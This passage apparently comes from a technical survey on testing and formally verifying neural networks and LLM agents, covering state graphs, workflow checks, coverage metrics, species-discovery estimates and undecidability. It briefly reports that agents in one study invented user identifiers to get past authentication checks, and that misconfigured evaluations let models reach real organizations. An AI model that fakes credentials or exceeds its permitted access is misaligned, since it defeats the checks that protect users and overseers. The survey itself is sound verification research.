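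This failure may be spurious. The agent might read a customer's address and then send a message saying only that an order has shipped. The three facts do not include what a message says, so every message sent while the agent holds data appears in the graph as a leak.

If the developer forbids sending while the agent holds data, only the first three states remain, and none is bad. The software must enforce this rule. An instruction in the prompt doesn't remove the arrow, because an unrestricted chooser may ignore the instruction. *Soteria* (2026) describes one way to enforce such rules, which is to reject any tool call that the current state of the agent's plan doesn't allow. The model then gets an error message and can try something else.

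Such a rule can also stop the agent from doing its job. In the example, the agent could no longer send a customer anything after reading the customer's record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agent behaviour, covers a study of two open-weight models on customer-service tasks. Blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. No one has replicated these figures.

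The main reason was that the agents kept inventing user identifiers to get past authentication checks. This also affects which facts the graph should record, since a graph that records only "logged in" cannot distinguish a genuine login from one with a false identity. Dantas and colleagues compare seven verification and enforcement systems and find that none fully addresses whether credentials are genuine.

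### Checking the workflow graph

Developers who define an agent as a workflow in a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI have already specified part of the graph. Each node in the workflow is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this workflow graph from four such frameworks and checks it without running the agent.

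In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails and drafts replies, but the developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for ordinary emails to the sending step. The tool reports the path to the step where the agent would get stuck. A test would find this error only if it included an ordinary email.

To check that a person always approves a sensitive action, the tool deletes every human-approval node and searches the rest of the graph. If the search still reaches the action, some path leads to it without approval.

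A node in such a workflow shows where the agent is but not what it has already done. To check a rule about the order of events, the tool therefore turns the rule into a small finite automaton and searches over pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state. The automaton state adds only the memory needed to check the rule, as "holding data" does in the three-fact example. A 12-node graph and a two-state automaton give at most 24 pairs.

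The rule must still express what the developer intends. One of the paper's rules is supposed to ensure that a person reviews each drafted email. But the paper's automaton reports a violation only when the agent drafts a second email before anyone has reviewed the first, so a workflow that drafts one email and sends it unreviewed would pass.

Xavier and colleagues prove that if the tool finds no violation of an ordering rule, no path through the workflow graph violates it. This result applies to the real agent only if the extracted graph includes every step and transition of the real workflow. In their 27 small test cases, the extraction found every node and edge. But for LangGraph, the tool recognises a human approval by looking for the word "human" in the step's name. An approval step without that word would cause a false alarm. More seriously, a step called "human_resources_lookup" could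 count as an approval when no person is involved.

### How large the graphs are and how well they have been tested

Xavier and colleagues tested their tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step, but these numbers don't measure how common such problems are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose. They also ran the structural checks on artificial graphs, and checking one with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second. They did not measure how many of the reported rule violations could never happen in practice.

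Size is more of a problem for agents with long plans. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software engineering, where a plan may have hundreds of actions. Most pre-deployment checks also require a finite workflow specified in advance, whereas most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. If an agent is a single model in a loop with every tool available, its workflow graph has only a few nodes and allows tool calls in almost any order. A graph of facts is more informative for such an agent, but someone has to build it.

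Language models can help with this, though their translations are unreliable. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn written plans into graphs of true-or-false facts, which a model checker then tested. About 7% of the cases gave no usable result. In the rest, the method correctly judged whether the plan was valid 95.9% of the time. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was correct 99.6% of the time. Some of the graphs also passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The formal check adds confidence only if the graph is right, and here the graphs were an additional source of error.

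Dantas and colleagues describe a similar problem with a formal language for planning tasks. On one benchmark, 96% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 25% had the correct meaning, compared with 34% for the best fine-tuned model. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims. One of these is that graph checks find structural defects in under a second, which only the Agentproof study supports. The evidence so far shows that these graphs are easy to search, but doesn't establish how well they match real agents.

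### Estimating the transitions from runs

The unrestricted chooser shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. If the developer has records of the agent's runs, the tester can count how often each action follows each abstract state and estimate a probability for every arrow. For example, suppose the three-fact agent reads private data in 400 of 1,000 runs and then sends something in 20 of those 400. The estimated probability of reaching the bad state is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%.

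*AgentGuard* (2025) describes a system that does this while the agent is running. The system builds a model of the agent's behaviour from its inputs and outputs, updates the model continually and uses a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely a failure is. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to warn of likely violations. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of the tasks. No one has tested it in other areas.

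These estimates assume that the abstract state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Otherwise, the same transition will have different probabilities in different runs. The unrestricted chooser does not require this assumption. The estimates also apply only to the model, prompt and kinds of user that produced the records.

Counting is least reliable for rare events. If the agent had sent nothing in any of the 400 runs where it read private data, the estimated probability would be zero and the arrow to the bad state would disappear. But as with sampled responses, seeing no such event in n independent runs shows only that its probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.75% for 400 runs. For a safety proof, the tester should therefore keep every permitted arrow, even if no run has used it.

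### How often new conversations reach new states

Records are more useful if the agent soon stops reaching new abstract states. Vatsa and Eiers provide the clearest data on this. In their study, agents help customers whose phones don't work, and language models play the customers. The researchers wanted to save model calls by computing the best next action for each abstract state in advance. Their abstract state has four parts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, whether anything prevents a fix, and which check from a fixed list to make next.

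The 1,721 conversations produced only 69 of these states, and none of the last 179 conversations added a new one. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 1.7% of similar conversations would reach a new state. Only two of the 965 test conversations did.

The number of states depended heavily on which facts the researchers recorded. When they recorded every check the agent had made instead of only the next one due, the same conversations produced 2,664 states. Of the last 100 conversations, 59 still added new states, and 518 of the 965 test conversations reached a state that had not appeared before. There are only 14 checks, but the agents kept making them in new combinations.

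It is unclear how far this result extends to safety testing. All the tasks come from one benchmark generator, and simulated customers may vary less than real ones. The researchers chose the four facts for deciding the next action, and new combinations of the facts that matter for safety might keep appearing for longer. The recorded state was also sometimes wrong, because the software that reads the facts from the text correctly identified whether the problem was fixed on only 95.7% of turns.

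Even perfect records would under-approximate the set of reachable states. The 69 states are those that cooperative customers and two particular models happened to reach, and an attacker might lead the agent to others.

### Transitions missing from the graph

The unrestricted chooser covers everything the model might do, but it does not cover anything the environment can do that the tester left out. This is the method's main weakness, because a missing arrow can make an unsafe system look safe.

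Suppose the developer of the three-fact agent forbids sending while the agent is logged in, instead of while it holds data. This works equally well in the original graph, because the agent can't hold data without being logged in. But the real service might log the agent out after 15 minutes of inactivity, while the data remain in its context. The agent could then log in, read, wait for the timeout and send, which would leak the data. The proof was correct for the graph, but the graph had no arrow for the timeout. The rule against sending while holding data would still prevent the leak, because it doesn't depend on the login.

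Test environments can have the same problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organizations. A graph that assumed the test environment was isolated would have had no arrow to an outside system, so even a complete search of it would not have revealed that the models could get out.

Testers can reduce this risk by treating the environment as an unrestricted chooser too, with an arrow for every event they can't rule out, though this leads to more false alarms. They can also compare the graph with recorded runs. If a run moves between two abstract states that no arrow connects, either the graph lacks a transition or the software has misread the facts. In the example, a single run with a timeout would show the problem, but this comparison can't detect a missing transition that no recorded run has used.

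## Measuring how much of the state space a test suite has visited

A tester who can't enumerate every state may still want to know how much of the state space a test suite has visited. Software engineers have long used a similar measure for code, called coverage. It is the percentage of items on some list, such as the lines of a program, that the tests have exercised. For a neural network, the hard part is deciding what to list.

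### What code coverage shows

Suppose the shop's software has one rule for refunds, which is to pay only if the customer is authenticated and the money goes to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, so a single approved refund brings it to 100%. Full branch coverage requires each decision to go both ways, so the tests must also include a refused refund.

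Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests in which each condition changes the decision on its own. The refund rule has the same logical form as an example in Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, where four tests are enough:

| Test | Original method | Gift card | Authenticated | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | refuse |
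| 2 | yes | no | yes | pay |
| 3 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | pay |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. Tests 1 and 2 alone give full branch coverage. But if the code mistakenly paid every authenticated customer, both would pass, and only test 3 would reveal the error. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, calls for MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic and accepts weaker measures for less critical software.

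Low coverage shows that the tests have missed part of the code, but high coverage doesn't show that the results were correct or that the code includes every necessary check. If the programmer had forgotten the authentication check, three tests with authenticated customers would still give 100% MC/DC.

Code can also work in one state and fail in another. The one-neuron network's update is a single line, which any test executes, but only ten 1s in a row take h above 0.999 at depth 10. Larger networks also run the same code for every input, multiplying matrices, adding offsets and applying activation functions in the same order. The weights, which are data, hold what the network has learned. Even if the programmer writes ReLU as an if-statement, one input usually runs both branches, because it turns some units on and others off. Almost any single input therefore covers all the code.

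### Counting units instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which treats each unit as an item to cover. For a test suite T and a network with N units,

NC(T) = (number of units whose output exceeds t for some input in T) / N,

where the tester chooses the threshold t. If t is 0, a unit counts as covered once it has been on.

In Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, the input (3, 2) turns on the first and second units, and (3, −2) turns on the first and third. These two inputs give 100% neuron coverage, but x₁ is the larger number in both. If a fault changed the first unit to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 10) and subtracted 10 from the output, the network would still correctly output 3 for both tests, and coverage would still be 100%. For (1, 2), however, it would output 1 instead of 2.

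Neuron coverage considers each unit separately, so a test suite can reach full coverage without visiting most activation patterns. In a network with N units, at most N inputs are enough to cover every unit that can be on, but there may be up to 2ᴺ patterns.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed finer versions in a framework called DeepGauge. They record the lowest and highest value of each unit on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts those that the tests visit:

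KMNC(T) = (number of sections visited) / kN.

Boundary coverage counts how many of the units' upper and lower limits the tests go beyond, and strong activation coverage counts only the upper limits they exceed. All of these measures are computed one unit at a time.

One could instead count activation patterns, a measure Sun and colleagues call safety coverage. Full coverage would take at least one test per linear region, or more than six million tests for the formation-flying network that Hyperlyve enumerated.

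### Counting pairs of units

Sun and colleagues propose a measure between these extremes, modelled on MC/DC. A unit i in one layer plays the part of a condition, and a unit j in the next layer plays the part of a decision. Two test inputs cover the pair (i, j) if i switches between on and off, every other unit in i's layer stays on or stays off, and j also switches. Sign-sign coverage is

SS(T) = (number of pairs covered by two inputs in T) / (number of pairs in adjacent layers).

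Two adjacent layers of 100 units have 10,000 such pairs. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

In their example, units A, B and C feed a unit D, whose value before ReLU is 2A − 7B + C. The letters in this formula stand for outputs after ReLU, while the table gives values before it:

| Unit | Input (0.1, 0) | Input (0, −1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | Switches off |
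| B | 0 | 2 | Stays on, since 0 counts as on |
| C | −0.1 | −1 | Stays off |
| D | 0.8 | −14 | Switches off |

The two inputs therefore cover the pair (A, D). But A did not cause D to switch. If only A had changed, D would have fallen to 0, which still counts as on. B's rise from 0 to 2 pushed D down to −14. This can't happen in MC/DC, where a condition can only be true or false. A unit can stay on while its value changes a great deal, so sign-sign coverage doesn't isolate causes as MC/DC does.

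On ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, the tests that Sun and colleagues generated reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image changes the label the classifier gives it. The generator looked for pairs of inputs that were as close together as possible, which is itself a good way to find adversarial examples, so the results don't show how much the coverage target contributed.

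### Coverage for recurrent networks

A recurrent network can visit many hidden states with the same set of units on, so Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, count regions of the hidden space. They run the network on training data, keep the few directions in which its hidden vectors vary most, and divide the resulting space into a grid of cells. Let M be the set of cells visited by the training data and V the set visited by the tests. Then

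basic state coverage = |V ∩ M| / |M|.

A second measure looks at cells that training never visited. The distance between two cells is the number of grid steps from one to the other, added up over all directions. If Bₖ contains the cells outside M that are at most k steps from the nearest cell in M, then

k-step boundary coverage = |V ∩ Bₖ| / |Bₖ|.

These are steps across the grid, not steps in time.

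For example, divide the one-neuron network's range into ten equal cells, numbered 0 to 9. Suppose the training sequences never contain two 1s in a row. The state is then below 1/3 after a 0 and between 1/2 and 2/3 after a 1, so with enough data M = {0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. A test suite with the sequences 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1 visits the states 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.75, so V = {0, 1, 2, 5, 7}:

| Measure | Cells to cover | Cells visited | Coverage |
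|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 67% |
| 1-step boundary | 4, 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 2-step boundary | 4, 7, 8 | 7 | 33% |
| 3-step boundary | 4, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 25% |

The test with two 1s in a row, a pattern that training never included, raises the boundary measure. But four 1s in a row are enough to reach cell 9, at h = 0.9375, so a suite could visit all ten cells without ever taking h above 0.999. In larger networks, some boundary cells may also be unreachable, so 100% coverage may be impossible.

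Du and colleagues tested basic state coverage on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser whose hidden vector of 2,048 numbers they reduced to three. A fifth of the training data visited 553 of 1,000 cells on their coarsest grid and 263,106 of a million on their finest. They then started with 100 recordings and spent 12 hours making small changes to them, such as adding noise, and keeping those that increased coverage. Coverage rose from 26% to 43% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28% on the finest.

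Du and colleagues also found that altered recordings with more transcription errors tended to share fewer cells with the originals. This is a reason to look for new cells, but it is weak evidence that coverage itself helps find faults, since a stronger distortion would probably change both the hidden states and the transcript. They left evaluating the boundary measure to future work.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

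In the first experiments, the inputs that DeepXplore generated had about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. But DeepXplore searches for inputs that both raise coverage and make similar networks disagree. Searching for disagreement finds errors by itself, so coverage may have contributed little to the improvement in accuracy.

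In a short 2019 paper, Li and colleagues argued that structural coverage could be misleading. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided spaces that coverage measures define, while natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that earlier studies had probably found faults because those studies searched for adversarial inputs, not because their coverage was high.

The following year, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly. They added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing adversarial attacks, then compared the resulting test suites. Suites with higher coverage tended to find fewer defects, contain inputs that were less natural, and be more biased towards particular output classes.

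These early studies mainly concerned image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on language models released between 2018 and 2023, with up to 7 billion parameters. The measures included neuron, multisection and boundary coverage, as well as newer ones based on correlations and causal links between units.

Their first experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of novelty. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified or 5,000 altered texts that it still classified correctly. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" left one model's answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong.

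Adding misclassified texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points in decoder-only models, such as Llama, while adding correctly classified texts raised it by 21.6 points. In encoder-decoder models, such as T5, the correctly classified texts raised it more, by 20.8 points compared with 19.9. Across all measures and types of model, the misclassified texts added only about 0.3 points more on average. Many of these differences were statistically significant over repeated runs, but they are too small to help judge whether a test suite contains errors.

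Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them. They report that coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings and 18 of 22 text-generation settings. Low coverage can therefore indicate that a suite is too repetitive. However, some measures reached their maximum too early to distinguish the sets. With a low threshold, neuron coverage for BERT was 100% on both the varied and the repetitive texts.

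They also tested whether coverage helps to generate failing inputs. Starting with 1,000 texts, a program made random changes such as replacing words with synonyms. The guided versions kept a changed text for further changes if it increased coverage:

| Guidance | Misclassified texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
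| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage found only 15 more failures than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination found 29% more. Ren and colleagues defend coverage on this basis, arguing that the signal from each measure is weak but builds up over many rounds. This seems fair, though the benefit is modest. About 12,900 random changes would be expected to find as many failures and would need no coverage calculations.

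Results for newer measures give mixed support to another defence of coverage, that better measures could overcome the problems of neuron coverage. The measure based on causal links responded slightly but consistently more to errors than to harmless changes. The measure based on correlations often fell when errors were added, because similar texts can reduce the variation in a set. A revised version of it depended on the order of the texts.

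The study provides little evidence about the failures that matter most in current models, because the errors came from small changes to texts rather than from harmful requests or instructions planted in a web page. Ren and colleagues also averaged each unit's values over all the tokens in a text, which can hide an unusual state that occurs at only one token.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) argue in *TestifAI* that neuron coverage doesn't correspond to meaningful changes in the input. Their tool lists operating conditions instead. With three changes to an image, such as blur, scale and contrast, and six levels of each, including no change, there are 216 combinations. The tool tests the 91 combinations that involve at most two changes and uses the results to predict accuracy on the other 125. In experiments with three or four changes, the error in its overall estimates was below 7%. Engineers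 can interpret these conditions more easily than a list of units, but the conditions don't show which internal states the tests reached.

### Estimating the chance of a new state

A tester can also estimate how likely the next run is to reach a new state, without first listing all the states. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and ecologists use it to estimate how often they will find new species. Marcel Böhme applied it to software in *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery". For software, a species can be any class of behaviour that the tester can recognise.

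If f₁ species have appeared in exactly one of n independent runs, the Good–Turing estimate is

U = f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose that each run ends in one state and that a randomly chosen run had come last. It would have revealed a new state only if no other run had reached that state, which is true of f₁ of the n runs. For example, if 50 states have appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the next run has about a 0.5% chance of reaching a new one. If each run passes through many states, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new states in the next run, and the chance of finding at least one is no higher than this number.

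We can check this estimate on the one-neuron network, which is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states after ten fair coin flips. In 1,000 runs, about 377 states should appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 37.7%. The true chance that the next run reaches a new state is also about 38%. After 10,000 runs, that chance is below 0.01%.

The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen states, but not how many there are or whether any are failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because the first error would be a previously unseen state.

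However, this works only if failures belong to different species from other behaviour, and even then the bound is only an estimate. Suppose the species are the ten cells of the one-neuron network, plus "failed" as an eleventh. After 1,000 runs of ten flips, the network will have ended in each cell many times, but there is a 38% chance that no run has failed. The estimate is then 0, even though one run in 1,024 fails on average. The 3/n rule is safer and gives an upper limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence.

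The method doesn't depend on how the software works, so a tester could use it for networks and agents, counting activation patterns, cells or combinations of facts as species. The estimate depends largely on what counts as a species. In Vatsa and Eiers's customer-support data, for example, new states were very rare when the state held four facts, but common when it held every check the agent had made. If every full context of a language model counts as a species, nearly every run is new, and the estimated chance that the next run will be new stays close to 100%.

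The runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution as future use. Separate conversations may meet both conditions, but successive turns of one conversation aren't independent. Runs in coverage-guided testing aren't either, because earlier results determine which inputs it tries next. A new group of users, a changed prompt or an updated model can make the old estimate wrong, so the tester needs new runs. An attacker can also make the estimate irrelevant by choosing inputs that lead to a state ordinary users would almost never reach.

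## What continuous states make impossible

In theory, a hidden vector consists of real numbers, which limits what any search of its states can achieve. Some questions about such systems have no algorithm that always answers them, and others have one that would need to visit far too many states. In some networks, tiny differences between states grow until a finite sample reveals little about the states outside it. Computers also round numbers, so the deployed network differs slightly from the theoretical one.

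### Questions that no algorithm can settle

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) study a ReLU network that controls a physical system. At each step the network reads the system's state and outputs a command, and the state and command together determine the next state. Schilling and Zimmermann ask whether any run, however long, leads from a given set of starting states to a given set of failure states. They prove that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

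The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. Its memory consists of two counters, c₀ and c₁, which can hold whole numbers of any size. Its program is a numbered list of instructions of four kinds:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to the next line.
- Subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is already 0, and go to the next line.
- Go to a specified line if a counter is 0, and otherwise go to the next line.
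- Stop.

No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann take this result from a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky and show that a network can run these programs.

The machine's whole state is three numbers, the current line p and the two counters, so the network needs only three inputs and three outputs. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. For each line ℓ, the network first checks whether the machine is on that line. When p is a whole number, the formulas

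u = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1)

a = ReLU(u − 2 ReLU(u − 1))

make a equal to 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The value a can then switch the instruction on or off:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New c₀ | New p |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c₀ | c₀ + a | p + a |
| Subtract 1 from c₀ | ReLU(c₀ − a) | p + a |
| Go to line m if c₀ is 0 | c₀ | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) ReLU(a − c₀) |

If a is 0, nothing changes. The network computes all the instructions in parallel, adds up the results and subtracts the extra copies of the old values. The physical system in this proof only passes the network's output back as the next state. If being on the "stop" line counts as a failure, the system fails exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that solved the reachability problem would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

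Six hidden layers with whole-number weights are enough, because a longer program makes the network wider but not deeper. Schilling and Zimmermann show that even one hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

The undecidability theorem rules out a method that finds a proof for every safe system, but it does not prevent proofs about particular networks. For example, suppose a program adds 1 to c₀ on line 0, goes back to line 0 from line 1 if c₁ is 0, and stops on line 2. A step-by-step search never finishes, because c₀ keeps growing. But no instruction changes c₁, so "c₁ is 0 and the line is 0 or 1" is an invariant, which proves that the program never stops. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, report that a prototype that infers invariants automatically performed orders of magnitude better on recurrent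 networks than earlier methods.

The theorem also depends on runs of unlimited length. For any fixed number of steps k, an algorithm can compute all the states the system reaches if the physical system is simple enough, such as one that switches between finitely many linear rules. Checking k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find any failure that exists. If there is none, the procedure runs forever, so an engineer can't tell while it is running whether a failure exists. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it can still be very hard, since checking even a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete.

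The other requirement is unlimited memory for numbers. Schilling and Zimmermann note that Siegelmann and Sontag proved undecidability even for networks whose activations stay between 0 and 1. Such a network can, for example, represent a counter's value n as 1/2ⁿ, which needs more digits as n grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) likewise relies on arbitrary precision to prove that transformers can carry out any computation. A network that stores a fixed number of values with a fixed number of digits has finitely many states, so a search through them must eventually end.

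### Too many states at finite precision

That search may be impossible to finish. A hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Grouping them into a grid with ten cells per dimension still leaves 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, and using two cells per dimension leaves about 10¹²³³. An engineer who can test a billion cells can divide only nine dimensions into ten parts each.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid listing the states, but for transformers there is a proven limit to how much this can help. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study fixed-precision transformers that read inputs of any length. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This result is stronger than NP-completeness,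 which leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists.

They also show that the smallest finite automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Automaton extraction can therefore fail to produce an automaton small enough to use, even when an exact one exists.

These figures cover all conceivable states or the worst case, but a search only has to handle the states it reaches. A network with two possible inputs and one starting state can reach at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 states within k steps, whether it has one unit or 4,096. A large hidden vector therefore doesn't prevent a shallow search. Determining what a shallow search shows about deeper states is harder.

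### When a shallow search covers deep states

Suppose that every step brings states closer together. More precisely, suppose there is a factor c below 1 such that, for any two states s and t and any input x,

|f(s, x) − f(t, x)| ≤ c |s − t|.

A system with this property is called contracting. Let D be the largest distance between any two of its states. If two runs receive the same k inputs, they end at most cᵏD apart, whatever states they started in.

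Now take any state that the system reaches after a long run. Keep only the last k inputs of that run and feed them to the system from its starting state. This shorter run ends within cᵏD of the original state, and a search to depth k will have found its endpoint. To come within a distance e of every reachable state, it is therefore enough to search to depth

k ≥ log(D/e) / log(1/c).

The one-neuron network, h' = h/2 + x/2, halves differences at every step, so c is 1/2, and D is 1. For e = 0.001, the formula gives 9.97, so a search to depth 10, with 1,024 states, comes within 0.001 of every state that the network can reach.

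A bounded search can prove safety for runs of any length in this way. If no state it finds lies within e of a failure, no reachable state is a failure. Suppose the one-neuron network fails when h exceeds 1.01. At depth 7 the largest state is 127/128, and every reachable state lies within 1/128 of a state the search found, so h never exceeds 1. The method cannot prove that h never equals 1, because at every depth k the largest state is exactly 1/2ᵏ away from 1.

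The required depth rises quickly as c approaches 1. With D = 1, e = 0.001 and two possible inputs, the numbers are:

| Factor c | Depth needed | Input sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 0.9 | 66 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 688 | about 10²⁰⁷ |

A search can avoid most of this work by dropping any new state that lies within a small distance δ of one it has already stored. Each drop introduces an error of at most δ, and each later step multiplies that error by at most c, so the total error is at most δ + cδ + c²δ + …, or δ/(1 − c), however many steps the search covers. For c = 0.9, δ = 0.0001 keeps the error within 0.001. If the state is a single number between 0 and 1, the search then stores at most 10,000 states. But the number of stored states can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state, and with ten such numbers the search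 might need around 10⁴⁰.

If steps enlarge the differences between states, neither a fixed depth nor a fixed grid gives this kind of guarantee. For example, the tent map sends h to 2h when h is at most 1/2, and to 2(1 − h) when h is larger. If the starting states are all the numbers from 0 to 1/2²⁰, the largest state after ten steps is only 1/1,024, but after 20 steps the states fill the whole range from 0 to 1. Starting with the numbers from 0 to 1/2¹⁰⁰ would delay this until step 100, so no single depth is enough for every starting set.

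A grid search of the tent map with one sample per cell can end after one cell, however fine the grid is. This happens if the sample in the first cell is 0, which maps only to itself. Following whole cells avoids this mistake, but the map's stretching then also enlarges any unreachable part of an over-approximation. An invariant can still help, because the state never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

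### Which case trained networks fall under

Researchers often measure a network's sensitivity by its maximum Lyapunov exponent. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as the average exponential rate at which nearby runs move apart. A positive exponent indicates chaos, and a negative one means runs settle into a fixed point or a repeating cycle. The exponent is about −0.69 for the one-neuron network, which halves differences, and +0.69 for the tent map, which doubles them.

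How a network with random weights behaves depends largely on the size of the weights. *KPFlow* (2025) describes a transition from collapse to fixed points when the weights are small to chaos when they are large. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, calculates the full set of Lyapunov exponents for a random network in the limit of infinitely many units and finds that the chaos is extensive, meaning the number of dimensions it involves grows in proportion to the number of units. A search of a large network of this kind therefore couldn't save much work by following only a few directions. But the chaos can be low-dimensional when the weights are heavy-tailed, with a few connections much stronger than the rest.

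Training changes the weights, so these results don't determine how a particular trained network behaves. One can measure its exponent, but the measurement is an average over sampled runs. A network might have a negative exponent on every sampled run and still amplify differences on some other input.

Proving contraction requires a condition that covers all states and inputs. For a network with the update h' = ReLU(Wh + Ux + b), a simple condition is that the matrix W shortens every nonzero vector by at least some fixed factor. ReLU can't increase the distance between two vectors, so the update also contracts.

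This test can reject networks that contract. Suppose a network has two units, with h₁' = ReLU(2h₂ + x) and h₂' = ReLU(x). A difference in h₂ can double as it moves into h₁, so the network fails the test, but any difference vanishes after two steps. If we measure distance as the larger of the difference in h₁ and four times the difference in h₂, every step at least halves it.

Better tests therefore look for a suitable way to measure distance. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) says a key challenge is finding sharp conditions that a computer can check efficiently, and it gives such conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which standard solvers can handle. According to the same paper, the sharpest earlier conditions for ordinary straight-line distance covered only symmetric weights.

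Many useful networks can't contract over their whole state space, because contraction gradually erases the effects of earlier inputs. If two runs of a contracting network receive the same inputs from some point on, their states converge. But a network that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd must keep its states for odd and even counts apart indefinitely. The network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on this task probably contracts differences within each group of equivalent states while keeping the groups apart. To verify such a network, an engineer would need to identify the groups first, for example by extracting an automaton, and then prove contraction within each one.

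Little is known about how common each kind of behaviour is among trained networks. A language model is a different case because its context is a list of tokens that stay exact, rather than fading, until the model drops them.

### Rounding changes the reachable set

In exact arithmetic, the one-neuron network never reaches h = 1. Now suppose a computer stores h with three binary digits after the point, so that every state is a multiple of 1/8. One computer drops the remaining digits. Another rounds to the nearest multiple and, if two are equally near, chooses the one with the even numerator. If every input is 1, the states are:

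| Step | Exact | Digits dropped | Rounded, ties to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.875 | 1 |

At the fourth step, the exact value lies halfway between 7/8 and 8/8, and the rule rounds it to 8/8. The same thing happens in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic after 25 steps. So a correct proof that h stays below 1 in exact arithmetic does not hold for the network on a real computer.

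Contraction limits the rounding error. Each rounding in this example moves the state by at most 1/16, and each later step halves that error, so the computed state always stays within 1/8 of the exact one. If the exact states stay more than 1/8 away from every failure state, the rounded network is safe too.

The tent map doubles a small error at each step. Starting from 0.3, its exact state goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. But binary arithmetic can't store 0.3 exactly, and with 64-bit numbers the computed state reaches 0 after 55 steps and stays there.

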